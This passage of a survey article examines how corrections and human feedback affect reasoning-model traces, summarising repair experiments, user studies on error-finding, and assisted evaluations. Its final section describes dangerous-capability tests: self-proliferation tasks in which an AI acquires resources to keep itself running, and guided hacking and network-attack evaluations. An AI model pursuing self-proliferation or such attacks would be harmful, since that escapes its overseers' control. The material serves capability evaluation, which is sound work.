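| QwQ-32B | Yes | 66.7 | 66.9 | 90.3 | 94.6 | 53.2 |
| o3 | Yes | 88.7 | 82.7 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 64.3 |

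Von Recum and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have developed an ability to find their own errors. The improvement since GPT-4 is clear, but reasoning training explains only part of it. R1-Distill-Llama-70B did worse than GPT-4 on logical deduction and word sorting, while a Qwen3 model without reasoning training easily beat GPT-4 on three of the tasks. The benchmark also tests whether a model can find an error in a finished chain, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a model can recognize a bad passage but still continue from it when it appears in the model's own trace.

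If these scores hold for live traces, telling a strong model where its arithmetic went wrong would help little, since it can find nine in ten such errors when asked to look. On word sorting, even o3 missed the first error more than a third of the time, so pointing out the line with the error should help more.

### What one repaired step is worth

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured how much a model gains from having the right step supplied. They cut a failed trace just before an error and compared continuations from that point with continuations that began with a repaired step. In the notation for the chance of success, if $p$ is the prefix before the error and $s^*$ is the right step, the value of the repair is

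$$V(p + s^*) - V(p).$$

In the earlier counting example, the chance of success was 60% before the critical line, 95% after the right line and 25% after the wrong one, "33 + 20 = 53". Replacing the wrong line with the right one therefore raises the chance by 70 percentage points. Li and colleagues instead compare the repair with a run that restarts from before the mistake. In the example, that run has a 60% chance of success, so the repair adds only 35 points.

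They also derive a limit on how much local errors can cost. Let $e_t$ be the distance between the model's probabilities for its next step and those of an ideal reasoner, and let $S_t$ be the difference in the chance of success between the best and worst next steps. The gap in overall success between the two, $\Delta J$, satisfies

$$|\Delta J| \le \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[S_t\, e_t\right],$$

where the average is over the prefixes that the ideal reasoner would write. In the counting example, the ideal reasoner always subtracts 6 and the model does so half the time, so $e_t$ is 0.5. $S_t$ is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, and their product is 0.35, the same 35 points. A step where the model often goes wrong costs little if every option leads to the same place, and a decisive step costs little if the model nearly always gets it right. Li and colleagues call the steps that decide the outcome critical reasoning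 nodes. They could not calculate $S_t$ and $e_t$ directly, because there are too many possible next steps, so they used repairs to find out which errors mattered.

Their first experiment used a puzzle in which a model applies rules that convert one resource into another until it holds a target item. As it searches, it must label every state it reaches as new or already visited. The researchers trained four Qwen3 models on worked examples, and a program checked every step, so they knew exactly where each failed run first went wrong. In 767 failures, the first error was the wrong label. They sampled four continuations for each case under three conditions:

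| What the model received | Successful continuations |
|---|---|
| Only the prefix before the error | 16.5% |
| The prefix and the correct label | 44.5% |
| The prefix and the whole corrected step | 45.4% |

One word therefore helped nearly as much as the full step. But the puzzle has only two labels, so telling the model that one is wrong also reveals the right one, and the effects of those two kinds of help can't be separated. In the counting problem, the model still has to find 47 after learning that 53 is wrong.

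Full repair helped the larger models more, raising accuracy from 10% to 32% for the 0.6B model and from 32% to 70% for the 14B model. All the models had completed only two of six passes through the training examples. With further training on the same examples, the three larger models solved 98–99% of test problems unaided. The repairs made up for something the models had not yet learned reliably, though they already had most of what they needed.

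### One repair in an ordinary trace

The second experiment is closer to everyday use. Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made four attempts at each GPQA Diamond question and each of 100 expert-level academic questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). GPT-6 Astra then read the failed runs without seeing the correct answers, marked 3,197 errors and wrote a minimal repair for each.

To separate gaps in the models' knowledge from slips, Li and colleagues turned each wrong step into a separate small question and asked the model that had made the error to answer it four times. They called the error reproducible if the model answered correctly no more than twice. Only 497 errors, or 15.6%, were reproducible. In the other 84%, the model could usually perform the step when given the premises and asked only for that step. It may not have been able to do so in the trace, where it also had to recognize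 which step was needed.

After leaving out incomplete records and repairs that revealed the answer, the researchers had 389 reproducible errors to compare.

| Model and test | Errors | Right from before the error | Right with the repaired step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, GPQA Diamond | 41 | 17.1% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPQA Diamond | 22 | 4.5% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, HLE | 272 | 5.1% | 5.9% |
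| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, HLE | 54 | 3.7% | 7.4% |

Overall, the repairs raised accuracy from 6.2% to 11.0%. The gains on GPQA Diamond were large but uncertain. They come from 15 more right answers among 63 errors, and the 95% intervals run from about 6 to 44 points for Qwen and 4 to 56 for DeepSeek.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference between the tests to what the models could do after the repair. In ordinary runs, both models answered about 90% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly, but only 25–35% of the HLE questions. A model that gets past one obstacle on a hard problem soon meets another. This explanation is plausible and agrees with the puzzle results, in which larger models gained more.

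The number of errors may also be a factor. GPT-6 Astra marked about four and a half errors per failed run. Cutting the trace before one of them removes everything that follows but leaves earlier mistakes in place, and repairing the fourth error helps little if the first has already ruined the solution. GPT-6 Astra recorded whether an earlier error remained, but the researchers don't report results separately for those cases. A person who corrects the most obvious mistake, which may come late in the trace, could have the same problem.

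Some repairs were also wrong. Another model, gpt-6.1-sol, checked 48 of them. It agreed with the location of the error in 42 cases and accepted the repair in 33 of those. The repairs were worst for Qwen on GPQA Diamond, where gpt-6.1-sol accepted 6 of 11. Sound repairs might therefore do better than the table indicates.

Accuracy rose by 3.6 points when ordinary slips were repaired and by 4.9 points when reproducible errors were, a difference well within the uncertainty. So a reader doesn't need to work out why the model made a mistake before deciding to correct it. Whether the model can solve the rest of the problem seems to matter more.

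A restart might have done better than either condition. Qwen answered 90% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly in ordinary runs, compared with 41% after a repair. The comparison is unfair to the repairs because they were tried only on questions the model had failed at least once, which are presumably harder than average. But Li and colleagues don't report how often fresh attempts solved these questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether it is better to repair a run or restart it.

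### When the help is most of a solution

In their guidability test, Li and Goyal gave a weaker model much more than one step of help on problems it rarely or never solved. The model received the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a trace by DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B or QwQ-32B before it could make mistakes of its own.

In mathematics, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had the best average, 9.2%, on a shared set of problems that all ten tested models found too hard. The table details its results on that set and on a larger set of problems that were hard for this model in particular.

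| Share of the stronger trace supplied | Right, shared set | Right, its own set | Guidance that already held the answer, its own set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.1% | 14.2% | 3.8% |
| 40% | 7.5% | 19.7% | 6.1% |
| 60% | 11.0% | 24.9% | 12.4% |
| 80% | 14.2% | 31.2% | 22.6% |

More guidance produced more right answers, but much of the extra guidance contained the answer. Across models and lengths, 18.6% of the guiding passages contained it. The weaker model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, could miss the answer even when it was there. When the model received 80% of a trace, that portion contained the answer in 46.2% of cases, but the model answered correctly in only 43.0%. Li and Goyal report that models often reject a correct derivation and take a wrong direction.

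The weaker models don't appear to be held back by the unfamiliar style of the stronger models' reasoning. When given the same kind of guidance on problems they could already solve every time, they succeeded in at least 98% of cases. Matching a model with its teacher didn't help either. Qwen3-1.7B learned partly from Qwen3-235B but did worse with guidance from it than with guidance from the other two stronger models.

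Li and Goyal conclude that models can't use correct reasoning to get beyond their own limits. The results on the shared set support this, but those on a model's own hard set are somewhat better. R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 20.8% of its hard problems when given the first fifth of a stronger trace, though only 5.4% of those passages contained the answer. Its success rate from scratch on the same problems was probably no more than 12.5%, the rate for a problem solved once in eight attempts. So a good opening sometimes helped, which is easier to reconcile with Bachmann and colleagues' finding that a small Qwen3 model gained a lot from the first fifth of a stronger trace. A single hint can help with problems just beyond a model's reach, but problems that ten models all fail may need several.

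The coding scores were higher. Li and Goyal checked them by closing the trace right after the guidance, so the model had to answer without further reasoning. With 80% of the stronger trace, Qwen3-1.7B got 82.6% right when it could continue reasoning and 77.4% when it couldn't, so nearly all of the success came from the supplied text. With 20%, the figures were 26.9% and 16.8%, so the model's own reasoning contributed more.

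The paper overstates its results when it says that, with longer guidance, most models did at least as well without further reasoning. At 80%, this was true of three of the seven models. The test is still useful for judging who solved a problem. If the model can answer correctly right after the help, without further reasoning, the helper probably solved most of the problem.

### Adding text and taking it away

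Deleting a mistake without replacing it gives up much of the benefit of knowing where it is. Li and colleagues removed the error in both of their main conditions, so their results also show the effect of deletion alone. In the puzzle, the model succeeded 16.5% of the time when they cut the trace at exactly the right place and let it try again, and 45.4% of the time when they also supplied the right step. After deletion alone, as with a restart, the model may repeat the mistake.

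The main Thinking Intervention experiments only inserted text, so they can't show whether a correction works better when the mistake remains visible or when it is removed. *Co-FactChecker* (Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) compares the two more directly. Its system helps a professional fact-checker judge a claim. A reasoning model retrieves documents and proposes a verdict, such as "mostly false", along with its trace. The fact-checker reviews both and writes comments in ordinary language.

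In one example, the model relied on an inauthentic source and judged a claim about gun laws true. Professional fact-checkers had used that source only to show where the claim was spreading, and had distinguished a ban on assault weapons from a ban on all guns. Given comments on errors like these, a second component called the editor removes a reasoning step, changes it, or adds guidance at the end of the trace. The system then deletes the old verdict and has the model continue from the edited trace. In the alternative method, called dialogue, the model receives the comments as a new message, and the old trace stays in its context.

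Sahnan and colleagues give a theoretical argument for editing a model's reasoning trace rather than correcting the model through dialogue. They assume that the expected loss from a wrong decision depends only on the facts and steps that the trace's argument relies on. An edit, chosen from a finite set, can delete or overwrite some of these. Dialogue can only add text, and the faulty trace still influences what the model writes, even though the model may respond in any way. They state that under these and further assumptions, editing can do better than dialogue when both have the same limit on how much they can convey.

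The argument assumes that a visible mistake can impair a model's reasoning even when the model also sees the correction. An ideal reasoner could ignore the mistake. Cheng and colleagues' results with failed drafts suggest that real models often can't, so the assumption is reasonable, but only an experiment can show how much editing helps.

In their own tests, Sahnan and colleagues report that editing outperformed both dialogue and fully automatic checking, and that human evaluators preferred it for its reasoning, verdicts and degree of control. In the automatic tests, a language model with access to the published fact-check and a marking guide replaced the expert and gave up to three rounds of feedback. Those tests therefore measure how well each method passes on what an informed critic already knows, not whether the critic could have found the error. The editing method also uses a reward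 model trained to score possible edits and choose better ones, so some of its advantage may come from this selection rather than from deletion itself.

Editing, unlike dialogue, can leave a trace that contradicts itself with no explanation. The model continues from the end of the edited trace, so later steps that depended on the mistake remain unless the editor changes them too. For example, someone might replace "33 + 20 = 53" with "33 + 20 − 6 = 47" but overlook "so the answer is 53" four lines later. Cutting everything after the repair avoids the contradiction but also discards any correct work that came later.

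### How much the timing matters

In research from 2026, steering text such as general reminders often worked as well when inserted at random places in a trace as at carefully chosen ones. This suggests that someone adding a general instruction needn't wait for the perfect moment. Timing matters more when correcting a particular step, because the correction can't come before the mistake, and each line written after the mistake may build on it.

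Even then, the delay probably matters more than the exact line at which the correction arrives. Wu and colleagues repeated their tests, cutting the trace at the ends of sentences and after fixed numbers of tokens, and found the same trends as when they cut it at fractions of its length. Accuracy generally fell as updates came later, and most models used extra tokens without recovering the lost accuracy. GPT-OSS was an exception on coding problems, where it did about as well with late updates as with early ones when given the sentences that vouched for the update.

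## User studies: whether people can find the wrong step in time

In most of the correction experiments, a program or a stronger model had already found the mistake. A person watching a run has to find it unaided, and early enough for a correction to help. The most direct evidence on finding mistakes comes from Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, who planted errors in short traces and asked people to point to them.

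### One planted error in about four steps

The researchers recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes. They had GPT-5 solve problems in six formats and kept 27 that it got right in every format. These came from GSM8K; HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages; and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult logic and symbol puzzles. The traces averaged 3.8 steps.

For the error-finding task, the researchers altered 42 traces so that each contained one error, either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. Each participant saw one problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without. For each trace, they picked the step they thought was wrong, or said that there was no error or that they couldn't tell.

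| Format | Chose the planted error | False alarms on correct traces | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Step by step | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Majority of several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Subproblems in order | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| General template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

People did best with plain step-by-step reasoning. The share who detected the error must have been at least as high as the share who located it, since picking the right step requires noticing that something is wrong. Yet slightly more people preferred the plan format, even though people using it failed to locate the error more than 40% of the time.

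Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are a poor guide to how well a format helps them check reasoning, but the subproblem format fits this conclusion less well than they suggest. Its weakness was false alarms, but it received the most votes for making errors easy to locate, and participants located 90.5% of its errors, the second-best result.

The false-alarm rates are uncertain, however, because each format received at most 50 judgements, divided between faulty and correct traces. Rates of 7.7% and 19.2% would correspond to 2 and 5 false alarms in 26 judgements, and a difference of three could easily be chance. The gap of almost 40 points between the step-by-step and plan formats in locating errors is less likely to be chance.

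The test probably made errors easier to find than they would be in practice. Participants saw the same problem six times, sometimes with correct working, so they could compare versions, which someone watching a single run can't do. The planted errors were also all false statements, not loops, abandoned good ideas or true steps that lead nowhere. For the HotPotQA questions, the researchers planted errors only in the subproblem and template formats, so the 95.5% for step-by-step reasoning comes entirely from arithmetic and logic problems.

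Even at these rates, a reader would interrupt many sound runs if errors were rare. If 100 of 1,000 traces contained an error, a reader using the step-by-step format would find about 96 of them and raise false alarms on 69 of the 900 sound traces, so about four in ten alarms would be false. With the plan format, the reader would find 57 errors and raise 173 false alarms, so three in four alarms would be false.

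People also seem to find it easier to spot a wrong step than to judge how much depends on it, which matters when deciding whether to interrupt. On a separate problem, Lim and colleagues asked participants which step led most directly to the final answer. Agreement between participants ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the formats, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Either the question had no clear answer or many participants misjudged it.

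### Longer traces and automatic warnings

A reader can easily review four steps, but many traces have a hundred or more. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models. Eight said they reviewed traces sometimes or often. The researchers showed the participants a trace with errors and asked them to understand it, find the wrong steps and work out what caused them.

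The participants looked for errors in different places. One examined the plan first, another looked for key assumptions and results, and a third searched the passages where the model repeated itself. Several found the trace too long. Four had trouble connecting conclusions to their premises where the model had corrected itself or changed direction. Some searched the web to check a step. These answers describe the difficulties well but don't measure how many errors people find.

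Chen and colleagues then built ReasonDiag, a tool that looks for errors before the reader does. It works in four stages:

1. A language model splits the trace into sentences, picks out those that make a checkable claim, and links each one to the earlier sentences it relies on.
2. A fact-checking program searches the web for evidence about the claims. If it finds no evidence, or the sources conflict, the tool marks the claim as an error.
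3. A language model translates each inference into formal logic, and a program called Z3 tests whether the conclusion follows. Even a small unstated assumption can make an inference fail.
4. The display shows suspected errors in red and draws lines from them to the later steps that depend on them.

In the researchers' example, a model has to work out how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. It subtracts using 1992 as the launch year, but the correct year is 1990. The fact check can catch this error, but a check of the logic alone would not, because the subtraction follows from the premise.

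To test the tool, ten annotators labelled the checkable sentences in 13 traces, 1,171 sentences in all. The relevant measures are recall, the share of real errors that a method flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are real errors.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 80.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5 with a simple yes-or-no prompt | 65.8% | 43.2% |

ReasonDiag found more errors, but on average about seven in ten of its flags were wrong. In the longest trace, which had 154 checkable sentences, it caught every error, but only about one in twenty of its flags was correct. It had misjudged one early sentence, and this misjudgement spread to the sentences that relied on it.

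Chen and colleagues prefer high recall because a reader can check a short list of suspected errors faster than a whole trace. That makes sense for a finished trace, but during a live run the model keeps writing while the reader checks each false flag. Some correct flags would not justify interrupting the model either, because the annotators also marked errors that the model later fixed.

The researchers then interviewed 16 people who used ReasonDiag in sessions of about 50 minutes. Each person examined two finished traces, one from a mathematics problem and one from a baseball statistics question. They rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors and 6.06 for diagnosing them. One participant said finding the cause of an error still took a "fair amount of reasoning". Everyone used the tool for both cases, so the ratings can't support the paper's claim that it works better than reading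 plain text.

The baseball case suggests that a display can help people find problems other than false statements. A doctoral student in machine learning without specialist knowledge of baseball noticed that the model's reasoning first described a player's statistics as uncertain and later treated them as established. He also found that a line of reasoning about another player, Roy White, stopped before the necessary comparison.

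### Where an error shows and where it began

The mathematics case shows why a reader may notice an error too late. The model wrote that it needed to borrow one from the thousands column but did not reduce the thousands digit. Several steps later, it got impossible values, such as a single digit equal to 10, and repeatedly went back to adjust the digits. A mathematics undergraduate started from the wrong final answer, followed the tool's red lines backwards and found the missed subtraction.

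Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, study this gap in automated checkers. A checker that works through a trace in order asks whether each step follows from the question and the steps it has already accepted. Let $I_i$ be 1 if step $i$ passes this test and 0 if it fails. The checker stops at

$$\tau_{\text{seq}} = \min\{i : I_i = 0\}.$$

An error can pass the test if it looks reasonable when it appears, and the checker may then reject a later step instead. Wang and colleagues therefore add a test that looks forward. Let $O_i$ be 1 if the next step can properly build on step $i$, and 0 if it can't. The checker now stops at

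$$\tau_{\text{exp}} = \min\{i : I_i = 0 \text{ or } O_i = 0\}.$$

This point can never be later than $\tau_{\text{seq}}$, because the checker responds to all the same warnings and to one more kind. But it only marks where the error shows. To find where the error began, the method lists up to five suspect steps, rewrites each one in turn, and tests whether the inconsistency goes away. A language model then uses these results and the order of the steps to select the likely origin.

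On 400 solutions to school-level mathematics problems, the new method found the first wrong step in 68–81% of the faulty solutions, depending on which language model did the checking. A forward-only method found it in 68–80%, so the extra tests made little difference. They helped more on medical reasoning, where a statement can sound plausible even after a wrong diagnosis. There the new method had a success rate of 27–42%, compared with 12–34% for the forward-only method, but it also accepted fewer of the correct traces.

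Both methods did worse as reasoning chains grew longer. On an arithmetic puzzle, the forward method's score fell from 99% on the smallest version to 47% on the largest, and the new method's fell from 98% to 57%. People may also lose accuracy on longer chains, but these experiments did not test human readers, so they don't show how many steps pass before a person notices an error.

For someone correcting a run, the gap determines how far back to cut. Suppose that the model in the counting problem writes:

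1. The range runs from 1 to 99.
2. It contains 33 multiples of 3.
3. It contains 19 multiples of 5.
4. Six numbers are multiples of both.
5. 33 + 19 − 6 = 46.

A reader who expects 47 notices the trouble at line 5, but that line follows correctly from the three before it. If the reader cuts just before line 5, the model will probably write 46 again. Cutting before line 3 may not help either, because the model will still be counting in a range that ends at 99, so the reader has to cut before line 1.

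When it isn't clear where an error began, cutting too late will usually do more harm than cutting too early. A run that keeps the original error may fail however well the model redoes the rest, while rewriting an extra 1,000 tokens costs one cent at the earlier price of 10 dollars per million tokens. A reader who suspects two steps should therefore normally cut before the earlier one and keep the steps above it. The exception is a hard problem, where the discarded tokens may contain an insight that the model rarely reaches. If the product allows only messages, "the range includes 100" should help more than "46 is wrong", because it addresses the cause.

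### Interfaces for editing the reasoning

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a prototype that turns a reasoning trace into a tree of topics. Users can add, edit, delete or regenerate parts of the tree before they see the answer. When the reasoning depends on an assumption about the user, such as their travel budget, the display pauses and shows the user a question about it.

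In the main study, 16 people each used Hippo for one personal dilemma and an ordinary text display for another. They could edit the reasoning in both. The dilemmas concerned a friend who takes advantage of the user's hospitality and parents who are struggling with money because of cognitive decline. Participants then rated the two systems out of 7:

| Rating | Editable text | Hippo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
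| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| Making sense of the reasoning | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence in their own decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Satisfaction with the response | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two systems were equivalent. The evidence for gains in control and understanding is fairly convincing. The evidence for a gain in confidence is much weaker, since its p-value is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05 and it was one of nine comparisons. The difference in satisfaction could well be due to chance.

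Pang and colleagues state that Hippo helps users quickly identify and interrupt erroneous reasoning, but their study used dilemmas with no agreed answer, so it can't test this. They do not claim that feedback made the answers more accurate. Participants watched the tree grow and could pause it, but the software apparently fetched the model's whole chain of reasoning before displaying it. If so, participants acted before the final answer but after the model had finished its original reasoning.

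The way people used Hippo is more informative about finding errors. They all responded when it asked for feedback, but they rarely edited the tree without a prompt. With the text display, only four people added their own experiences or opinions. One participant said, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." An edit button is not enough if the reader can't tell which part needs attention. Automatic questions can help direct that attention, but they can also come at the wrong moment. When a neuroscientist later tried Hippo on a question about memory, it stopped to ask about something that did not confuse him. One of the study's participants also said that too many questions made the model seem less capable.

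In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) has the model divide its reasoning into self-contained steps, each with a goal, its premises and a partial result. Clicking on part of a step highlights the earlier parts it relies on, which could help a reader trace an error to its origin. After the model finishes, users can comment on a faulty step, and the model writes a new answer from the comment and the steps up to that point. If a user comments on the step where an error becomes visible instead of the earlier step where it began, the error stays in the steps the model reuses.

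In Schröppel's tests on mathematics problems, models were about as accurate with this format as with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Users rated the format more useful and easier to use. The results don't show that users' corrections improved the answers.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Interaction*, do report better answers. Their users also act after generation, by editing a finished response as they might revise a document. The software then:

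1. compares the edited text with the original to find the changes;
2. emphasizes the changed parts, removes filler and hides numbers elsewhere that the model might copy;
3. deletes most of what follows the edit, since it may depend on the mistake;
4. has another language model condense the result, and sends it with the original question in a new session.

This is more like restarting with a better prompt than continuing a trace. The researchers compared it with pointing out the mistake in a follow-up message. On their set of difficult science and mathematics questions, the model answered 54.2% correctly before any correction. After one round, accuracy was 65.2% with messages and 74.9% with edits, and after four rounds it was 80.4% and 86.7%. Performance fell when the researchers removed either the text processing or the rewriting model, so some of the advantage comes from the software rather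 than the user's edit.

In these large tests, a program that could see reference solutions made the corrections instead of a person, as in the automatic tests of the Co-FactChecker system.

Zhou and colleagues checked the program against students on 200 hard problems that the model had initially failed. With students making the corrections, the model solved 10 problems within one round, 58 within two, 112 within three and 172 within four. This is the best evidence here that people's edits can fix a failed answer, though mostly after several attempts. Zhou and colleagues did not compare students' edits with students' messages, so the results don't show that editing worked better for them.

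The program's own totals were exactly 0, 50, 100 and 150, so the researchers may have chosen the problems by how many rounds the program needed. If they did, the program's resemblance to the students is weaker evidence that it behaves like a person.

Zhou and colleagues also warn that a model may faithfully follow a mistaken correction. Lim and colleagues' participants raised false alarms on 8–21% of correct traces. If they had been able to edit those traces, some would presumably have replaced sound steps with wrong ones, and these edits would do more harm in an interface that makes the model follow edits more closely.

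### Reading while the model writes

None of these studies clearly shows how well people find errors while a model is still reasoning. Most participants examined finished traces at their own pace, and the study that measured how often people found errors used traces of about four steps. The results are therefore only indirect evidence of how well people would find errors in a long trace as the model writes it.

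Length alone could make false alarms much more common. Suppose a reader has the lowest false-alarm rate in Lim and colleagues' study, 7.7% for every four steps, and reads an error-free trace of 97 steps, the length of the mathematics trace in Chen and colleagues' interviews. If the groups of four steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.923^{24}$, or about 85%. This estimate is crude, because sentences and steps differ in size and people may become more careful after a false alarm, but it shows that a low false-alarm rate on short traces doesn't guarantee a low rate on long ones.

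A live reader also has to keep up with the model. Reading and generation speeds vary, but suppose someone reads 240 words a minute, a token is about three quarters of a word, and the model writes 50 tokens a second. The reader then covers 320 tokens a minute, or about 5.3 a second, so the model writes more than nine times as fast.

If an error is at token $n$ of a trace with $T$ tokens, the reader reaches it after $n/r$ seconds, where $r$ is the reading speed in tokens per second. The model finishes after $T/g$ seconds, where $g$ is its writing speed. The reader gets to the error before the model finishes only if

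$$\frac{n}{T} < \frac{r}{g}.$$

At the assumed speeds, $r/g$ is about 0.11, so someone who reads every word can catch errors only in the first 11% of the trace before the model finishes. The model writes a 10,000-token trace in 200 seconds, and by then the reader has reached about token 1,070. A trace of 128,000 tokens would take the model about 43 minutes to write and the reader 6 hours and 40 minutes to read, and checking the reasoning would take longer.

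Skimming at twice the speed would raise the limit to 21%, and a model that wrote only 10 tokens a second would raise it to 53%. Agents also stop writing while they wait for a test or a web page, which gives the reader time to catch up. A summary takes less time to read but may omit the error.

Many people won't read even the first 11% of the reasoning. All 16 participants in Pang and colleagues' study used chatbots more than once a week, but nine rarely reviewed the reasoning and two never did. One participant spent less than a minute skimming it in the text display.

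Someone with limited time should probably read the opening of the trace closely, since it likely contains the model's interpretation of the question and its first plan. Mistakes there are among the hardest for a model to recover from without help, and a reader has a realistic chance of reaching them in time. To catch errors later in a long trace, the reader would need to pause the model or use a tool that flags suspicious steps.

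## Assisted evaluations: telling missing ability from poor elicitation

Unlike someone reading a live trace, evaluators can pause the model and study the transcript for as long as they like before deciding what to say. They can then measure how much help the model needs. If a small hint is enough, the model was probably close to success, but if it still fails when given most of a solution, it probably lacks an ability the task requires.

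### Counting help in bits

In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind quantified this idea using tests of self-proliferation, meaning an AI system's ability to set up its own infrastructure and acquire the resources to keep itself running. The UK AI Security Institute's *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, a later reimplementation of the ten tasks, describes three ways of running them. The agent can attempt a whole task alone, or evaluators can divide the task into milestones and test each one separately. In the third, a human expert helps if the agent fails all ten unguided runs at a milestone.

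From then on, the model proposes 16 possible actions at each step instead of one. The software lists them from most to least probable, and the expert picks one that makes progress. If the expert picks number $i$ on the list, the evaluators charge the agent

$$b = \log_2\,[\,i(i+1)\,]$$

bits of help.

| Position of the chosen action | Bits charged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 6.2 |
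| 16 | 8.1 |

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Three such answers can single out one of eight proposed actions, so choosing among eight supplies at most 3 bits. The formula counts more than 3 bits for the eighth action because it doesn't treat the actions as equally likely. It gives the action at position $i$ in the model's own ranking a probability of $1/[i(i+1)]$, which is 1/2 for the first, 1/6 for the second and 1/72 for the eighth, so the count rises the further down the ranking the expert has to go.

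A total of $b$ bits corresponds to an estimated success rate of $2^{-b}$. If the expert picks the first, second and eighth actions in three successive steps, the steps total 9.8 bits, which gives an estimate of 1/864, or about 0.1%.

Phuong wanted a measure that would change before the pass rate did. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk about this work, Phuong (2024) explained that a benchmark gives only a yes or no, whereas the number of bits should fall relatively smoothly as models improve. Evaluators could then plot this number over time to predict when a model will pass a test it now fails.

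The count may serve that purpose on a single task, but it is a poor estimate of the success rate. Every step adds at least one bit, even when the expert simply takes the model's first choice. GPT-3.5 Turbo completed a simple task, repeatedly doubling a number, 96% of the time. The bit count gave an estimate of 0.4%, about what eight first choices would produce. On a programming task that the same model completed only 1% of the time, the estimate was 0.8%. The easy task therefore looked harder than the difficult one because it had many trivial steps.

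A written correction can supply far more information than a choice. "You have counted the multiples of 15 twice" is roughly ten tokens long. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to 16.6 bits, so the sentence could carry at most 166 bits. The true figure is much lower because most sequences of tokens are nonsense, but a correction chosen from a thousand plausible ones can still supply about 10 bits.

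The bit count measures how much the helper specified, which may be very different from how much of the work the helper did. The answer to the counting problem must lie between 0 and 100, so "47" carries at most 6.7 bits but leaves the model with nothing to do. If eight continuations end in different totals and an expert picks the one that ends in 47, the expert has solved the problem with only 3 bits.

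### Guidance in fixed steps

Evaluators can also decide on the help in advance and give every model the same amount. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) does this for 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, where contestants must find a secret string called a flag. In the unguided mode, the agent receives the task and up to 15 turns. In the guided mode, it answers a series of questions about intermediate steps, with up to five turns for each, and the last question asks for the flag. The researchers compare success on that last question with success in the unguided mode. Each model had one attempt.

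| Model | Tasks solved unguided | Tasks solved with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 5 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 3 |

Guidance raised the total only from 31 to 35, and three models did slightly worse with it. With one attempt per task, a change of one or two tasks could easily be luck. Without guidance, GPT-4o also went from five solved tasks to seven when the researchers gave it three attempts and kept the best, so retrying helped as much as guidance did.

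Besides directing the model's attention, the guidance gives it extra turns and information. An agent that faces five questions has up to 25 turns instead of 15, and a later question can reveal the answer to an earlier one. In the researchers' example, GPT-4o could not say which file contained a weakness. The next question named the file, and GPT-4o answered it correctly. Its success on the final question therefore doesn't show that it could have found the file.

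On the hardest task, which took the first human team almost 25 hours, the questions pointed to the right technique, but every model still failed. This is better evidence of a missing skill, although different tools might have changed the result. With guidance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 11 tasks when it had a fuller terminal and three attempts, compared with seven on the standard set-up.

Those models are now old, but researchers still use the tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) runs a "hard" variant of 39 of them with only two tools, scores only the flag, and averages three separate runs instead of keeping the best. It allows up to three submissions per run, so an agent can learn that its first flag was wrong. This gives the agent some help, much like telling it to "check your work".

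OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* (April 2025) reports a test with clearer levels of help. The agents had to carry out complete attacks on two simulated computer networks, one modelled on a small online shop and one much simpler. In the normal condition, they received the goal and a means of access. In the second, they also received a rough plan, and in the third, partial code for the solution.

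No model completed either attack unaided or with the plan, but o3 and o4-mini completed both with reasonably high accuracy when they had the code. On the shop network, these two models got further with the plan than without help, but both got stuck at the same stage. They evidently needed to know where to look, but they also needed the code to get past that stage. Some earlier models failed on the same network even with the code, which they did not always read properly, so their failure may reflect how they follow instructions more than their hacking ability.

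OpenAI ran the shop scenario 30 times in each condition. A model with a 9.5% chance of success would fail 30 times in a row about 5% of the time, yet it would succeed at least once in 12 attempts about 70% of the time. Thirty failures are therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability than they appear. OpenAI calculates its confidence intervals by resampling the observed attempts, and resampling 30 failures can only produce 30 failures. It warns that these intervals can be too narrow when a pass rate is near zero.

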